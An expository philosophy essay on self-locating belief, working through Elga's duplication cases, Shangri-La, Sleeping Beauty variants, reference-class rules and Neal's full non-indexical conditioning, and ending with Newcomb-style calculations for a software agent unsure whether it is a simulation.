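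Elga imagines that Al has trouble falling asleep because he knows that tails will put him in a coma. If Al trusted his memories when he woke, he would announce with relief, "I made it!" But after tails, the duplicate would announce the same thing. Al can therefore work out before falling asleep that somebody will wake up confident of heads however the coin lands, even though the chance of heads is only 10%. Elga thinks that Al's knowledge of the set-up defeats his trust in his memories.

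Al's belief about the duplication is what gives him reason to doubt his memories. If researchers copied him secretly, he and his duplicate would both reasonably go on trusting their memories, and one of them would be wrong. If Al had good reason to believe in a duplication that never took place, he should doubt his memories even though they were all accurate.

### Right about Dr. Evil, perhaps wrong about the reader

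If Dr. Evil stopped trusting his memories altogether, he would undermine his reasons for taking the letter seriously. He believes the letter because he remembers that the Philosophy Defense Force never sends false messages. A referee raised a similar problem about the hundreds of brains in vats that Dr. Evil might install to protect himself. He thinks the brains exist because he remembers creating them. If he trusts that memory, the referee argued, he should also trust that he is their creator and not one of them.

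Elga answers that whoever has Dr. Evil's memories can trust them as accurate first-person records of what happened to Dr. Evil, but that the memories do not establish that this person is Dr. Evil. Somebody with credence 1/2 in being Dup can therefore be certain that Dr. Evil installed the brains but only half confident that "I" did.

Elga compares this to receiving transplanted memories from someone else's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. If you knew about the transplant, the memory should make you confident that somebody once held such a bear, but you should also be confident that you never did.

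This partial trust depends on an assumption that Elga states in a footnote. Dr. Evil believes that people can duplicate memories, but not that anyone can fabricate them. If he thought the Force could invent childhood memories, he would have to wonder whether anyone had lived the childhood he remembers.

### Could memories count for a little?

On Pryor's milder view, Al's knowledge of the set-up only partly undermines his memories of being Al. For those memories to raise his credence in heads from 10% to 12%, for example, Al would need to be about 55% confident that he is Al before he learns that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads.

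The extra 0.05 has to come from the prior weights, because Al and the duplicate would each have these memories with certainty, which makes the likelihoods equal. Giving the duplicate's location about four fifths of the weight of Al's produces this increase, so the view is a mild form of Center Bias. Elga could object, as he did to full trust, that Al can foresee that whoever wakes will be a little too confident of heads.

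A defender of Pryor's view can respond to that objection by accepting the foreseeable error. On the night before, Al is sure that he is Al and knows that he will wake only if the coin lands heads, so the person who wakes after tails with too much confidence in heads is somebody else. Al might reasonably care how accurate that person's beliefs are, but he need not treat them as his own future beliefs.

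### When the copy has forgotten something

Elga's duplicates remember everything the original remembers. Ordinary forgetting can break this match even within one life. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in a passage reproduced on Pablo Stafforini's website under the heading *amnesia*, describes taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but later unable to remember the second half of it. During that half hour, Parfit writes, he was on a psychological branch line that would end when he fell asleep. He remembered his past, but nobody would later remember his thoughts from that half hour.

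A copy can lack some of the original's recent memories in the same way. Suppose researchers copy a woman named Nora overnight, preserving everything except any memory of a phone call that evening. A friend phones Nora on three evenings in four. The next morning, Nora and the copy wake in matching rooms. Both know about the copying, its defect, and how often the friend phones. Before consulting their memories, each gives equal weight to being Nora and being the copy.

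| Who one might be | Prior weight | Chance of remembering a call | Chance of remembering no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The copy | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

If the friend did phone, Nora remembers the call, which no copy could, so she is certain that she is Nora. The copy remembers no call, so she can't rule out being Nora. Before considering her memories, she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. The chance of remembering no call is 1/4 if she is Nora and 1 if she is the copy. Multiplying gives 1/8 for Nora and 1/2 for the copy, so her credence that she is Nora is 1/5. Theorists who first settle the credence in each possible world get 1/8 instead.

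This asymmetry is compatible with the symmetry of having the same evidence. The copy is wondering whether she is Nora on a morning after the friend didn't phone, when Nora's memories would match hers exactly. She is not wondering whether she is the woman in the other room who remembers the call. On an internalist view of evidence, if the occupant of one fully specified centered world could, for all she knows, be in another, the reverse also holds. The possibility can hold one way but not the other only when each woman asks about a role, such as being Nora, whose occupant may have different evidence in different worlds. Externalists can allow an asymmetry even between two particular locations, as when Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon and Dup does not know where he is.

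The copy would lose her doubt if she learned that the friend had phoned, even if she never recovered the memory of the call. If Nora did not know about the defect in the copying, remembering the call would not help her. The table shows how their conclusions vary with what both women know.

| What both women know | Nora, who remembers the call | The copy, who does not |
|---|---|---|
| The copy remembers no call, but the friend may not have phoned | certain that she is Nora | could be either |
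| The friend phoned, and the copy does not remember it | certain that she is Nora | certain that she is the copy |
| The friend phoned and Nora remembers it, but the copy may remember it too | could be either | certain that she is the copy |
| The copy lacks one of Nora's memories, but nobody has specified which | could be either | could be either |

In the last row, both women know for certain that their memories differ, but this doesn't help either of them much. Nora cannot tell whether she has all of Nora's memories, and the copy cannot find a gap by looking for something she does not remember. A woman can know that she is the original only if she knows which memory the copy lacks. The copy is usually less able to know this, because the process that removed the memory may also have removed any knowledge that it existed.

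### Shangri-La

False memories can create doubt even when there is no copy. In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller to Shangri-La whose guardians toss a fair coin to decide his route, sending him through the mountains on heads and by sea on tails. If he comes through the mountains, he keeps his memories of the journey. If he comes by sea, the guardians replace his memories of the voyage with memories of a journey through the mountains as he enters. The traveller knows all of this.

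Suppose the coin lands heads. On the mountain path, the traveller sees the mountains and is certain of heads. He then steps through the gate. Nobody tampers with his memory, and nothing surprising happens. Yet Arntzenius argues that his credence in heads should fall to 1/2, because he would now have the same memories whichever way he had come. The updating rule agrees:

credence in heads = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

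There is only one traveller, and his two candidate locations are in different possible worlds, so INDIFFERENCE does not apply. His credences are equal because the coin is fair. If it had a 90% chance of heads, his credence in the mountains would be 0.9. According to Elga, O'Leary cannot rely on his memory because he is confident that his state occurs twice in history. The traveller's state occurs only once, but he cannot rely on his memory either, because he would have been in the same state after tails.

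The traveller also cannot partly trust his memories, as Dr. Evil can, because they may be of a mountain journey that nobody made. The sea route resembles the ordinary sceptical hypotheses that Elga gives very little credence, but the traveller knows the chance that the guardians would deceive him, so he cannot simply treat the deception as far-fetched.

Arntzenius used the case against two principles. Conditionalization requires a person to respond to new evidence by dropping the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the rest, which can never lower a credence of 1. Reflection requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. The traveller on the mountain path has credence 1 in heads and knows that this credence will soon be 1/2. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) replied in *Stopping to Reflect* that the examples do not reveal new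 limits on these principles. The rule that uses only prior weights and present evidence applies to the case without difficulty, since it gives no separate weight to the traveller's earlier certainty.

One can still doubt that the traveller should lose his certainty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post called *Shangri La Variations*, asks how someone about to enter by the mountain path should plan to change his beliefs if he wants them to be as accurate as possible. By his own lights the best plan is to stay certain. If one measures inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, certainty costs him 0 and a credence of 1/2 costs him 0.25. But a plan made before the toss looks different. Whatever credence *x* in the mountains he adopts on finding himself with mountain memories, he will adopt it after either route, at an expected cost of

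1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × *x*²,

which is lowest when *x* is 1/2. The plan to stay certain is better only for someone who can make his later beliefs depend on the route itself, which his later evidence does not reveal.

An externalist might claim that the mountain traveller's evidence does reveal which way he came. His memories come from the mountains in the ordinary way, so perhaps he still knows his route. If evidence is what one knows, he should then remain certain of it, while a traveller who came by sea should have credence 1/2. One reply is that the guardians' procedure destroys this knowledge, just as the letter may destroy Dr. Evil's knowledge that he is on the moon.

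The case also shows that a remembered proof can give an agent little or no evidence that she isn't a simulation. Suppose she remembers checking yesterday that she was in the real room, as every real agent would. If the predictor would give every simulated agent the same memory, her credence that she is simulated stays the same. If only one simulated agent in ten would have the memory, an initial credence of 1/2 falls to 1/11.

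### Memories that return a minute late

In Nora's case the copy never recovers the missing memory. Cian Dorr (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty: in Defence of Elga*, considers a case in which the memory is only delayed. He changes the Sleeping Beauty problem from Elga's (2000) *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, in which researchers wake a person once or twice depending on a coin toss. Bradley (2003) quotes Dorr's version in full in *Sleeping Beauty*.

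In a case Dorr describes in a summary on his *Publications* page, researchers wake Beauty briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, however a fair coin lands. They toss the coin on Monday night. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that destroys her memories of Monday's waking. If it lands heads, they give her a weaker drug that only delays those memories. After heads, her first minute awake on Tuesday is exactly as it would have been with the stronger drug. Then the memories return, and she realises that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads.

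During the first minute, Beauty could be in any of four locations. The coin is fair and she wakes twice either way, so she gives heads and tails 1/2 each. Monday and Tuesday feel the same whichever way the coin landed, so by INDIFFERENCE she splits each half equally between the two days. If a minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Nothing else has changed, so the other three locations remain equally likely.

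| Location | Credence in the first minute | Credence after a minute with no returning memories |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

These figures assume that a memory is not part of Beauty's evidence until she can retrieve it. That is reasonable if her total evidence is what she can reason from, because she cannot use the suspended memory during that first minute. Memories she could retrieve with effort are harder to classify, because a person who could settle who she is by thinking for a second longer seems to have the means of settling it already.

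Bradley accepts all the figures in the table. He rejects Dorr's next step, which is to argue that because a minute's delay is irrelevant, Beauty should also have credence 1/3 in heads in the original problem. Bradley replies that in the variant, Beauty might have had a flood of memories that would have made her certain of heads, so the absence of that flood is evidence for tails. In the original problem, nothing could have made her certain of heads. Elga's defence of COMA, which moves from a five-minute delay to none, is open to a similar challenge, since a man who stays awake for five minutes rules out a possibility by doing so, and a man who wakes in COMA does not.

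### Choosing before the memory returns

In Dorr's variant, Beauty knows in the first minute that her evidence may soon change, but this gives her no reason to change her credence in heads yet. There is a 1/4 chance that her memories will return, raising it to 1, and a 3/4 chance that they won't, lowering it to 1/3. Her expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as her present credence. Reflection works here, unlike in Shangri-La, because Beauty loses no information during the minute.

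A difference Beauty has yet to observe would matter now if observing it were bound to push her credence in one direction. In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr imagines her waking in total sensory deprivation and opening her eyes to the weather shortly afterwards. He attacks a view on which her credence in heads should be 1/2 while her eyes are closed and should fall towards 1/3 once she sees the weather, whatever it is. Dorr finds it absurd for her to wait, since she has no need to look if every possible observation would justify the same lower credence.

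When the direction is unknown, a later difference can still give her a reason to put off a choice. Suppose someone offers Beauty a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. In the first minute the ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so buying it at once gains her 10 cents on average. If the offer stays open, she does better to wait and buy only if her memories return, which gains her 60 cents with probability 1/4, or 15 cents on average. If the offer expires within the minute, she should buy.

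The same holds in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the real agent's memory of the morning's train journey is suspended and will return a minute after she sees the boxes, while the simulated agent's will never return, and both know the setup. Until then they are subjectively indistinguishable, and each has credence 1/2 in being the simulation. If they have to choose at once, one-boxing is better by $499,500, as it would be if the memory were never going to return. If they can wait, each learns which she is from whether her memory returns. The real agent then takes both boxes, and the simulated agent takes one if she cares about the real agent's money.

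Waiting therefore earns $500 more on average than one-boxing immediately (0.5 × $1,000), and the real agent leaves with $1,001,000. Waiting also makes the prediction wrong, so a predictor who wanted to be right would require an answer within the minute.

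## Agents with different evidence who still change the odds

Once the real agent's memory of the train journey returns, she knows that she is not the simulation, so it is no longer one of her candidate locations. But even when an agent's evidence differs from hers, so that she could not be that agent, its existence may affect how likely it was that anyone would have her evidence.

Neal shows this with a story that involves no copying or memory loss. A sailor divides his time between two ports, and in each a woman wants a child by him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he has not read. You are his child. You know all this, but not which port the book lists first or whether you have a half-sibling.

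You cannot be the half-sibling, who would have a different mother and live in a different city. But the chance that your mother would have a child by the sailor was 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so your credence in heads should be

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

If you later find the book and your city comes first in it, your mother would have had you whether the coin landed heads or tails, so your credence returns to 1/2. The possible half-sibling favours tails only while, for all you know, heads would have left your mother childless.

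### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known dispute about such cases is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her briefly on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads, she then sleeps until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday's waking with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. Halfers say her credence in heads should then be 1/2, and thirders say it should be 1/3.

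Lewis, a halfer, argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday, that only relevant new evidence should change it, and that on waking she learns only that today is Monday or Tuesday, which has no bearing on the coin. Elga, a thirder, considered what she should think if she were then told that it was Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and her credence in heads for a fair coin not yet tossed should be 1/2. "Heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday" should therefore get equal credence. By INDIFFERENCE, so should "tails, Monday" and "tails, Tuesday". All three are equal, so each gets 1/3.

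Lewis assigns 1/2 to "heads, Monday" and 1/4 each to "tails, Monday" and "tails, Tuesday", so on his view Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Neal calls this ridiculous, because she then knows nothing relevant that a stranger would not know after a good night's sleep. Titelbaum points out in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008) that this change also rules out a natural defence of Lewis's argument, namely that learning where one is in the world should never change one's credences about what the world is like.

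Double halfers, who settle the credence in each possible world first, avoid the 2/3 by keeping Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. In a later paper, Titelbaum raised a problem for them by adding a second fair coin that affects nothing. The researchers toss the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and they ask Beauty how likely it is that *today's* coin lands heads. A double halfer has credence 1/2 that it is Monday and the coin lands heads, and 1/4 that it is Tuesday, when the chance of heads is 1/2. Her total is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, although both coins are fair. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

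Thirders also appeal to betting. Neal supposes that at every waking Beauty can take a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. If it is 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents and accepts. Over many runs accepting is profitable, since she wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads. A halfer can reply that the bet is profitable because she makes it twice after tails, so its profitability is no evidence of how likely tails is.

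*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) argues that betting favours thirding in additive games, roughly those in which Beauty's total payout is the sum of what she earns at each waking. It concedes that some other natural class of games might favour halfing, but expresses doubt that such a class would be more compelling. The argument also depends on how Beauty chooses. Suppose going left pays $5 after heads and going right pays $2 per waking after tails. Always going left is the better plan, with an expected payout of $2.50 against $2. But a thirder who treats her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way at both wakings compares 1/3 × $5 with 2/3 × $4 and goes right.

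### Who belongs in the reference class

Handling agents with slightly different evidence requires a general rule. Conitzer (2015) remarks in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to other cases and do not always generalise it fully.

Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* is one candidate. Under it, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. Your credence in a world is then proportional to

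prior credence × (members of the class with your evidence ÷ all members of the class).

Members of the reference class with different evidence count only toward its total size, so worlds that contain many of them lose credence. The Doomsday Argument works this way. Suppose you think it equally likely that 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live, and you know that you are roughly the 60 billionth. One person has your birth rank either way, but that person is a thousand times smaller share of the larger population, so the odds of the larger population fall from even to 1 to 1,000. This shift comes entirely from the number of later people, even though you know from your rank that you are not one of them.

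Neal's main objection is that the result depends on the choice of reference class. If descendants who put computers in their brains no longer count as human, and only such people would ever colonise the galaxy, then a long future adds nobody to the class and the argument fails. Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, which many theorists accept is partly up to the individual. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. Bostrom's comparison would be stronger if someone could identify the belief about the world that a choice of class expresses.

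Neal also tests self-sampling by adding a Prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty. He wakes on both days however the coin lands, with his memory of Monday erased. If he wakes and finds Beauty awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake after tails but had only a 1/2 chance of doing so after heads. The two can talk and pool everything they know, but Beauty's credence stays at 1/2 if her reference class contains only her own wakings.

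A halfer can answer that Beauty's being awake is news only to the Prince, because he might have found her asleep and she could not have. Alternatively, the two can share a reference class. If it contains only their wakings in the experiment, Beauty's are one of three after heads and two of four after tails, and both arrive at a credence of 2/5 in heads. If it contains every waking of every human being, both arrive at almost exactly 1/3, the thirder's answer. Self-sampling therefore gives the halfer's answer only with a narrow reference class, and there is little reason to accept 2/5 beyond the fact that the two agree on it.

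The *minimal reference class* removes the need to choose a class by admitting only observers with exactly your evidence. The share of members with your evidence is therefore 1 in any world that contains such an observer, and the rule only eliminates worlds that contain none. Future humans then do not affect your credences, so the Doomsday Argument no longer arises. In Sleeping Beauty, the rule gives the double halfer's answers.

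The minimal class faces Bostrom's problem of *freak observers*. In a large enough universe, faulty instruments and frauds will mislead some people who otherwise share all your memories. Someone will remember a measurement that favours a theory whether or not the theory is true, so with the minimal class neither possibility loses any weight and the measurement doesn't support the theory. A slightly wider class solves this, since most people who make the measurement get the right result. Neal notes that how much wider the class is doesn't matter here, although the result of the Doomsday Argument depends on it.

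### Counting only the agents who match

Generalised Thirding needs no such choice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states the rule for games in which a player may forget what happened earlier. Let *I* be the set of points in the game that the player cannot tell apart from her own. Any point outside *I* gets credence 0, and a point *h* inside it gets

probability of reaching *h* ÷ expected number of times she is at a point in *I*.

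In Sleeping Beauty, the expected number of wakings is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, so "heads, Monday" gets a probability of 1/2 ÷ 3/2 = 1/3.

Neal shows that self-sampling gives the same result if one adds the *self-indication assumption*, on which your existence is evidence that your reference class is large. This multiplies the credence in each world by the size of the class, which cancels self-sampling's division by the same number. Only the prior credence and the number of observers with your evidence remain, so the choice of class doesn't matter as long as it includes everyone who might have had your evidence.

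Under Generalised Thirding, an agent who was always going to have different evidence has no effect on the odds. Neal's example is the theory that bacteria are intelligent. The Earth has about 10²¹ bacteria for every human, so self-sampling among all intelligent beings cuts the odds of this theory by a factor of 10²¹, on the grounds that if it were true, you would probably have been a bacterium. Generalised Thirding doesn't change the odds, because no bacterium could have your memories.

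The standard objection to thirding is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication favours the first by a trillion to one and will dismiss almost any experiment against it, since the chance that the experiment is wrong is greater than one in a trillion.

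Neal replies with another companion. He takes Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a special region of the galaxy. If that region holds a tenth of the stars, thirding favours by ten to one the rival theory that such planets form everywhere. Suppose also that a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true, and that those in the Sun learn that the Earth has people on it. They don't know where in the galaxy the Sun lies, so they will think this discovery ten times as likely if Earth-like planets form everywhere. Once they have talked to us, we have the same evidence as they do, so we should agree with them.

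Neal grants that this does not refute self-sampling, which also produces agreement if humans and star-beings share a reference class. But the star-beings would then have to start out favouring Marochnik's theory ten to one, just because it makes them a larger share of all observers. His reply covers theories that differ in how densely observers are spread. When theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher supports no clear conclusion.

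### Technicolor Beauty

The three rules give different answers when Beauty sees coloured paper on waking. In one version, the paper is always red on Monday and blue on Tuesday. In another, a die roll decides which day gets which colour. The table shows her credence in heads, assuming she sees red in both coloured versions.

| Rule | No paper | Red always on Monday | Colours assigned by a die roll |
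|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among Beauty's wakings | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Minimal reference class | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Generalised Thirding | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In both coloured versions, an agent who sees red paper can rule out being at the waking with blue paper. When the colours are fixed, the blue waking affects the odds only under self-sampling, where it makes seeing red less typical after tails. When a die assigns the colours, a possible second waking affects the odds under the other two rules because it gives another chance of seeing red.

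Titelbaum devised the die-roll version, *Technicolor Beauty*. A friend on the experimental team rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If the number is odd, he puts out red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, he reverses the order. Beauty knows this arrangement, and when she wakes she sees the red paper.

On Sunday, she could already ask herself whether she would be awake on the red-paper day. After tails she certainly would be, since she wakes on both days. After heads she would be only if Monday was the red day, a chance of 1/2. Seeing the paper tells her that she is awake on the red day, so ordinary conditioning gives

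credence in heads = (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

The calculation doesn't use INDIFFERENCE or any assumption about what Beauty should think on learning that it is Monday. The red paper lets her refer to today as "the red-paper day", a description she could have used on Sunday, so she can safely apply the usual updating rule.

Titelbaum considers the objection that the version with coloured paper is no longer the original problem. His reply works like Dorr's argument about the weather. Just before Beauty sees the paper, her credence in heads should be the same as in the original problem. Since seeing either colour would make it 1/3, it must already be 1/3. *Titelbaum’s Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* objects that his own general theory gives the halfer answer when the puzzle is changed very slightly.

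Halfers can also resist the first step, because whether a random draw produced the evidence matters here, as it did with the small ball in Bradley's urn. If Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from her wakings, her chance of seeing red is 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If her evidence is only that she sees red at some point, her credence in heads falls to 1/3. A thirder denies that there was a draw, since both wakings take place after tails.

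Double halfers accept 1/3 in Technicolor Beauty but keep 1/2 in the original. Titelbaum examines the version of their rule that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defends, and regards this difference as a serious objection to it. The coloured paper only serves to distinguish the two wakings, and a fly in the room or a cough in the middle of an experimenter's question would do so just as well. Under this rule, Beauty's credence in heads drops below 1/2 as soon as she notices anything that she is not certain to notice at the other waking too, yet it is hard to believe that a cough gives her any evidence about the coin.

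### Conditioning on every detail

Neal also imagines a fly in the room, and uses it to argue for 1/3 from the start. It may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will also differ between the two days, which will affect her thoughts at least slightly. Real wakings are therefore never subjectively indistinguishable, even if the differences don't reveal which day it is.

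Neal's *full non-indexical conditioning* uses all of this. "Indexical" refers to words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Beauty conditions on everything she remembers and experiences, but only on the fact that *somebody*, at some time, has those memories and experiences. She ignores the further fact that they are hers. Let ε be the chance that a given waking has exactly the details she finds, and suppose that the details of the two wakings are independent. The chance that some waking has them is ε after heads and 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε² after tails. Her credence in heads is therefore

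ε ÷ (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 ÷ (3 − ε).

The answer is almost exactly 1/3 when ε is tiny, as it would be in any realistic experiment. If the only varying detail were a fly that goes up or down with equal chance, ε would be 1/2 and the answer 2/5. If the wakings were certain to match exactly, ε would be 1 and the answer 1/2.

This explains why a cough hardly changes Beauty's credence on Neal's approach. She notices countless details the moment she wakes, so her credence is already about 1/3 before the cough. The double halfer's credence drops suddenly only if the two wakings are exactly alike up to the cough, which Neal thinks is arguably impossible for a human being. A program, however, can receive the same text on every run, and for such a program full non-indexical conditioning agrees with the halfers.

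Neal insists on conditioning on every detail of your evidence because using only some of it can mislead. Suppose you are one of an unknown number of recruits in an experiment, anywhere from 1 to 20 with equal chance. Each recruit tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, having 20 recruits becomes about seven times as likely as having one. If you add your age, hair colour, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding, it becomes 20 times as likely, since each recruit adds a separate tiny chance that someone exactly like you takes part. Conditioning on the indexical fact that the experimenters recruited you gives the same answer. The other recruits have different evidence, so you could not be any of them, but their number still affects how likely your evidence was.

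This reasoning uses no reference class. When it is very unlikely that anybody would have your exact memories, it gives the same result as self-sampling combined with self-indication, and therefore as Generalised Thirding. They also agree on the Presumptuous Philosopher, since more observers make it more likely that someone has your memories.

### When everyone's memories occur somewhere

The agreement ends when the universe is so large that somebody is almost certain to have your memories. If each of *n* independent observers has probability ε of having them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which grows in proportion to *n* at first and then levels off at 1. If ε is one in a million, someone with your memories is about ten times as likely to exist under a theory with 10,000 observers as under one with 1,000. The chance is almost the same under theories with 10 million and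 100 million observers, because such a person is practically certain to exist under both.

Freak observers cause trouble again. Suppose a trillion people share all your memories up to the moment when you read an instrument that errs once in a billion times. About a thousand of them will see the wrong reading. Somebody with your memories therefore sees "left" whether the truth is left or right, so full non-indexical conditioning gives you no reason to believe the instrument. Generalised Thirding still works, since about a trillion people see "left" if the truth is left and about a thousand do if it is right, so the odds are a billion to one in favour of left. If there are infinitely many observers, however, thirders too need a way to compare infinite numbers.

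Neal accepts the difficulty but argues that it is remote. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores a single bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. He estimates that no more than about 10⁴² observers could ever live in the observable universe. We should therefore expect a chance duplicate of you only in a universe larger than the observable one by a factor with some 30 billion digits. Inflationary cosmology, the theory that the early universe expanded enormously, does imply an infinite universe, and Neal concedes that his method fails in that case. For now, he recommends ignoring the infinity, as everyone does in daily life, because he doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could matter to conclusions about our small region.

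Neal's estimate covers duplicates that arise by chance, whereas a predictor makes one on purpose. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who simulates the agent only if a coin lands tails. If the simulation is exact, somebody has the agent's evidence however the coin lands, so full non-indexical conditioning leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. Dividing that equally between being the real agent and being the simulation gives credence 1/4 in being the simulation. If each room also contains a fly and enough other random details to make an exact match very unlikely, tails provides two chances of the agent's evidence instead of one. The probability of tails then rises to 2/3, and the credence in being the simulation rises to 1/3. Generalised Thirding gives 1/3 in both cases. Under Neal's method, making the copy slightly less like the agent makes the agent *more* confident of being the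 copy, provided the details don't show which of them is real.

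## How much overlap changes a causal reasoner's choice

Theorists who disagree over whether an agent should have credence 1/4 or 1/3 in being the simulation still give the same advice in Newcomb's problem, because both figures are far above the point at which a causal reasoner switches from two boxes to one. Let *p* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. One-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real box if it is the simulation and forfeits $1,000 if it is real, so one-boxing is better when

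*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

This holds whenever *p* is above 1/1,001 (just under 0.1%). At a credence of 1/2 the advantage is the $499,500 calculated earlier, and at 1/1,001 it is zero. The calculation again assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.

### When the simulation may read something else

We can use the threshold to calculate how often a simulation's evidence has to match the agent's. Suppose the real software agent, whose only evidence is its prompt, always reads prompt A. The predictor runs one simulation, which reads A with probability *s* and B otherwise, and fills the real box according to the simulation's choice, whichever prompt it read. The agent knows all of this and reads A.

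Under Generalised Thirding, the agent compares the expected number of readers of A, which is 1 for real agents and *s* for simulations. The agent's credence in being the simulation is therefore *s* ÷ (1 + *s*), and one-boxing is better when *s* is above 0.001. Double halfers first assign a credence to each possible world. Because the real agent reads A whatever the simulation reads, double halfers keep credence *s* that both read A and divide it equally between the two readers. Their credence in being the simulation is *s*/2, so one-boxing is better for them when *s* is above 2/1,001, or about 0.002.

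| Chance *s* that the simulation reads A | Advantage of one-boxing for a thirder | Advantage of one-boxing for a double halfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 | about −$500 |
| 0.0015 | about $499 | about −$249 |
| 0.01 | about $8,911 | $4,005 |
| 1 | $499,500 | $499,500 |

If the agent knows that its only copy reads B, it is certain that it is real and takes both boxes, however large the prize. If it knows only that the copy has a 1% chance of reading A, it takes one box. A small chance of a match can therefore be enough when the agent doesn't know what the copy reads. An even smaller chance can be enough if the real agent's prompt is also drawn at random. In the earlier example with a million possible texts, each text was as rare for the real agent as for a simulation, so the rarity cancelled out.

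A simulation that reads B can tell that it is the simulation, since the real agent never reads B, and it will take one box for the real agent's sake. When *s* is 0, the predictor fills the real box, but the real agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, so the forecast is wrong. To forecast a causal reasoner's choice correctly, the predictor has to make the prompts match often enough to keep the real agent unsure whether it is the simulation.

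### When the payoffs are closer together

The threshold is low because the payoffs differ by a factor of a thousand. If the transparent box holds *x* and the opaque box may hold *z*, one-boxing is better when *p* is above *x*/(*x* + *z*). For a thirder, the chance of a match must be above *x*/*z*. In the table, *x* is always $1,000.

| Possible prize in the opaque box | Credence needed | Chance of a match needed by a thirder | Chance of a match needed by a double halfer |
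|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| $10,000 | 9.1% | 10% | 18% |
| $2,000 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| $1,000 | 50% | never better | never better |

Philosophers sometimes state the puzzle with the larger prize only 100 or 10 times the smaller one, which makes it easier to believe that a person values money in proportion to the amount. The credence an agent needs for one-boxing depends on how many times more she values the larger prize. If a million dollars is worth only a hundred times as much to her as a thousand, she needs a credence above 1/101, even with Newcomb's original sums.

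The Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier is more demanding. By cooperating, the agent gains 3 if it is the simulation and loses 2 if it is real, so it cooperates only if its credence in being the simulation is above 2/5. If there is one simulation, which matches the agent's evidence with probability *s*, a thirder cooperates when *s* is above 2/3 and a double halfer when *s* is above 0.8. At these stakes, a distant party who wants a causal reasoner to cooperate has to reproduce the reasoner's evidence most of the time.

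### More simulations, each with less influence

Running more simulations raises the agent's credence that it is one of them, but this doesn't always strengthen the case for one-boxing. Suppose the predictor runs 1,000 simulations, each with a 0.001 chance of reading A, while the real agent always reads A. The expected number of simulated readers is 1, so a thirder has credence 1/2 in being simulated, about 500 times as high as with a single simulation. But if the predictor picks one simulation at random and acts on its choice, each simulated choice has only a 1/1,000 chance of determining the box's contents. One-boxing therefore gains the real agent $1,000 in expectation if the reader is simulated and costs $1,000 if the reader is real. The agent is indifferent, just as it was with one simulation and the same value of *s*.

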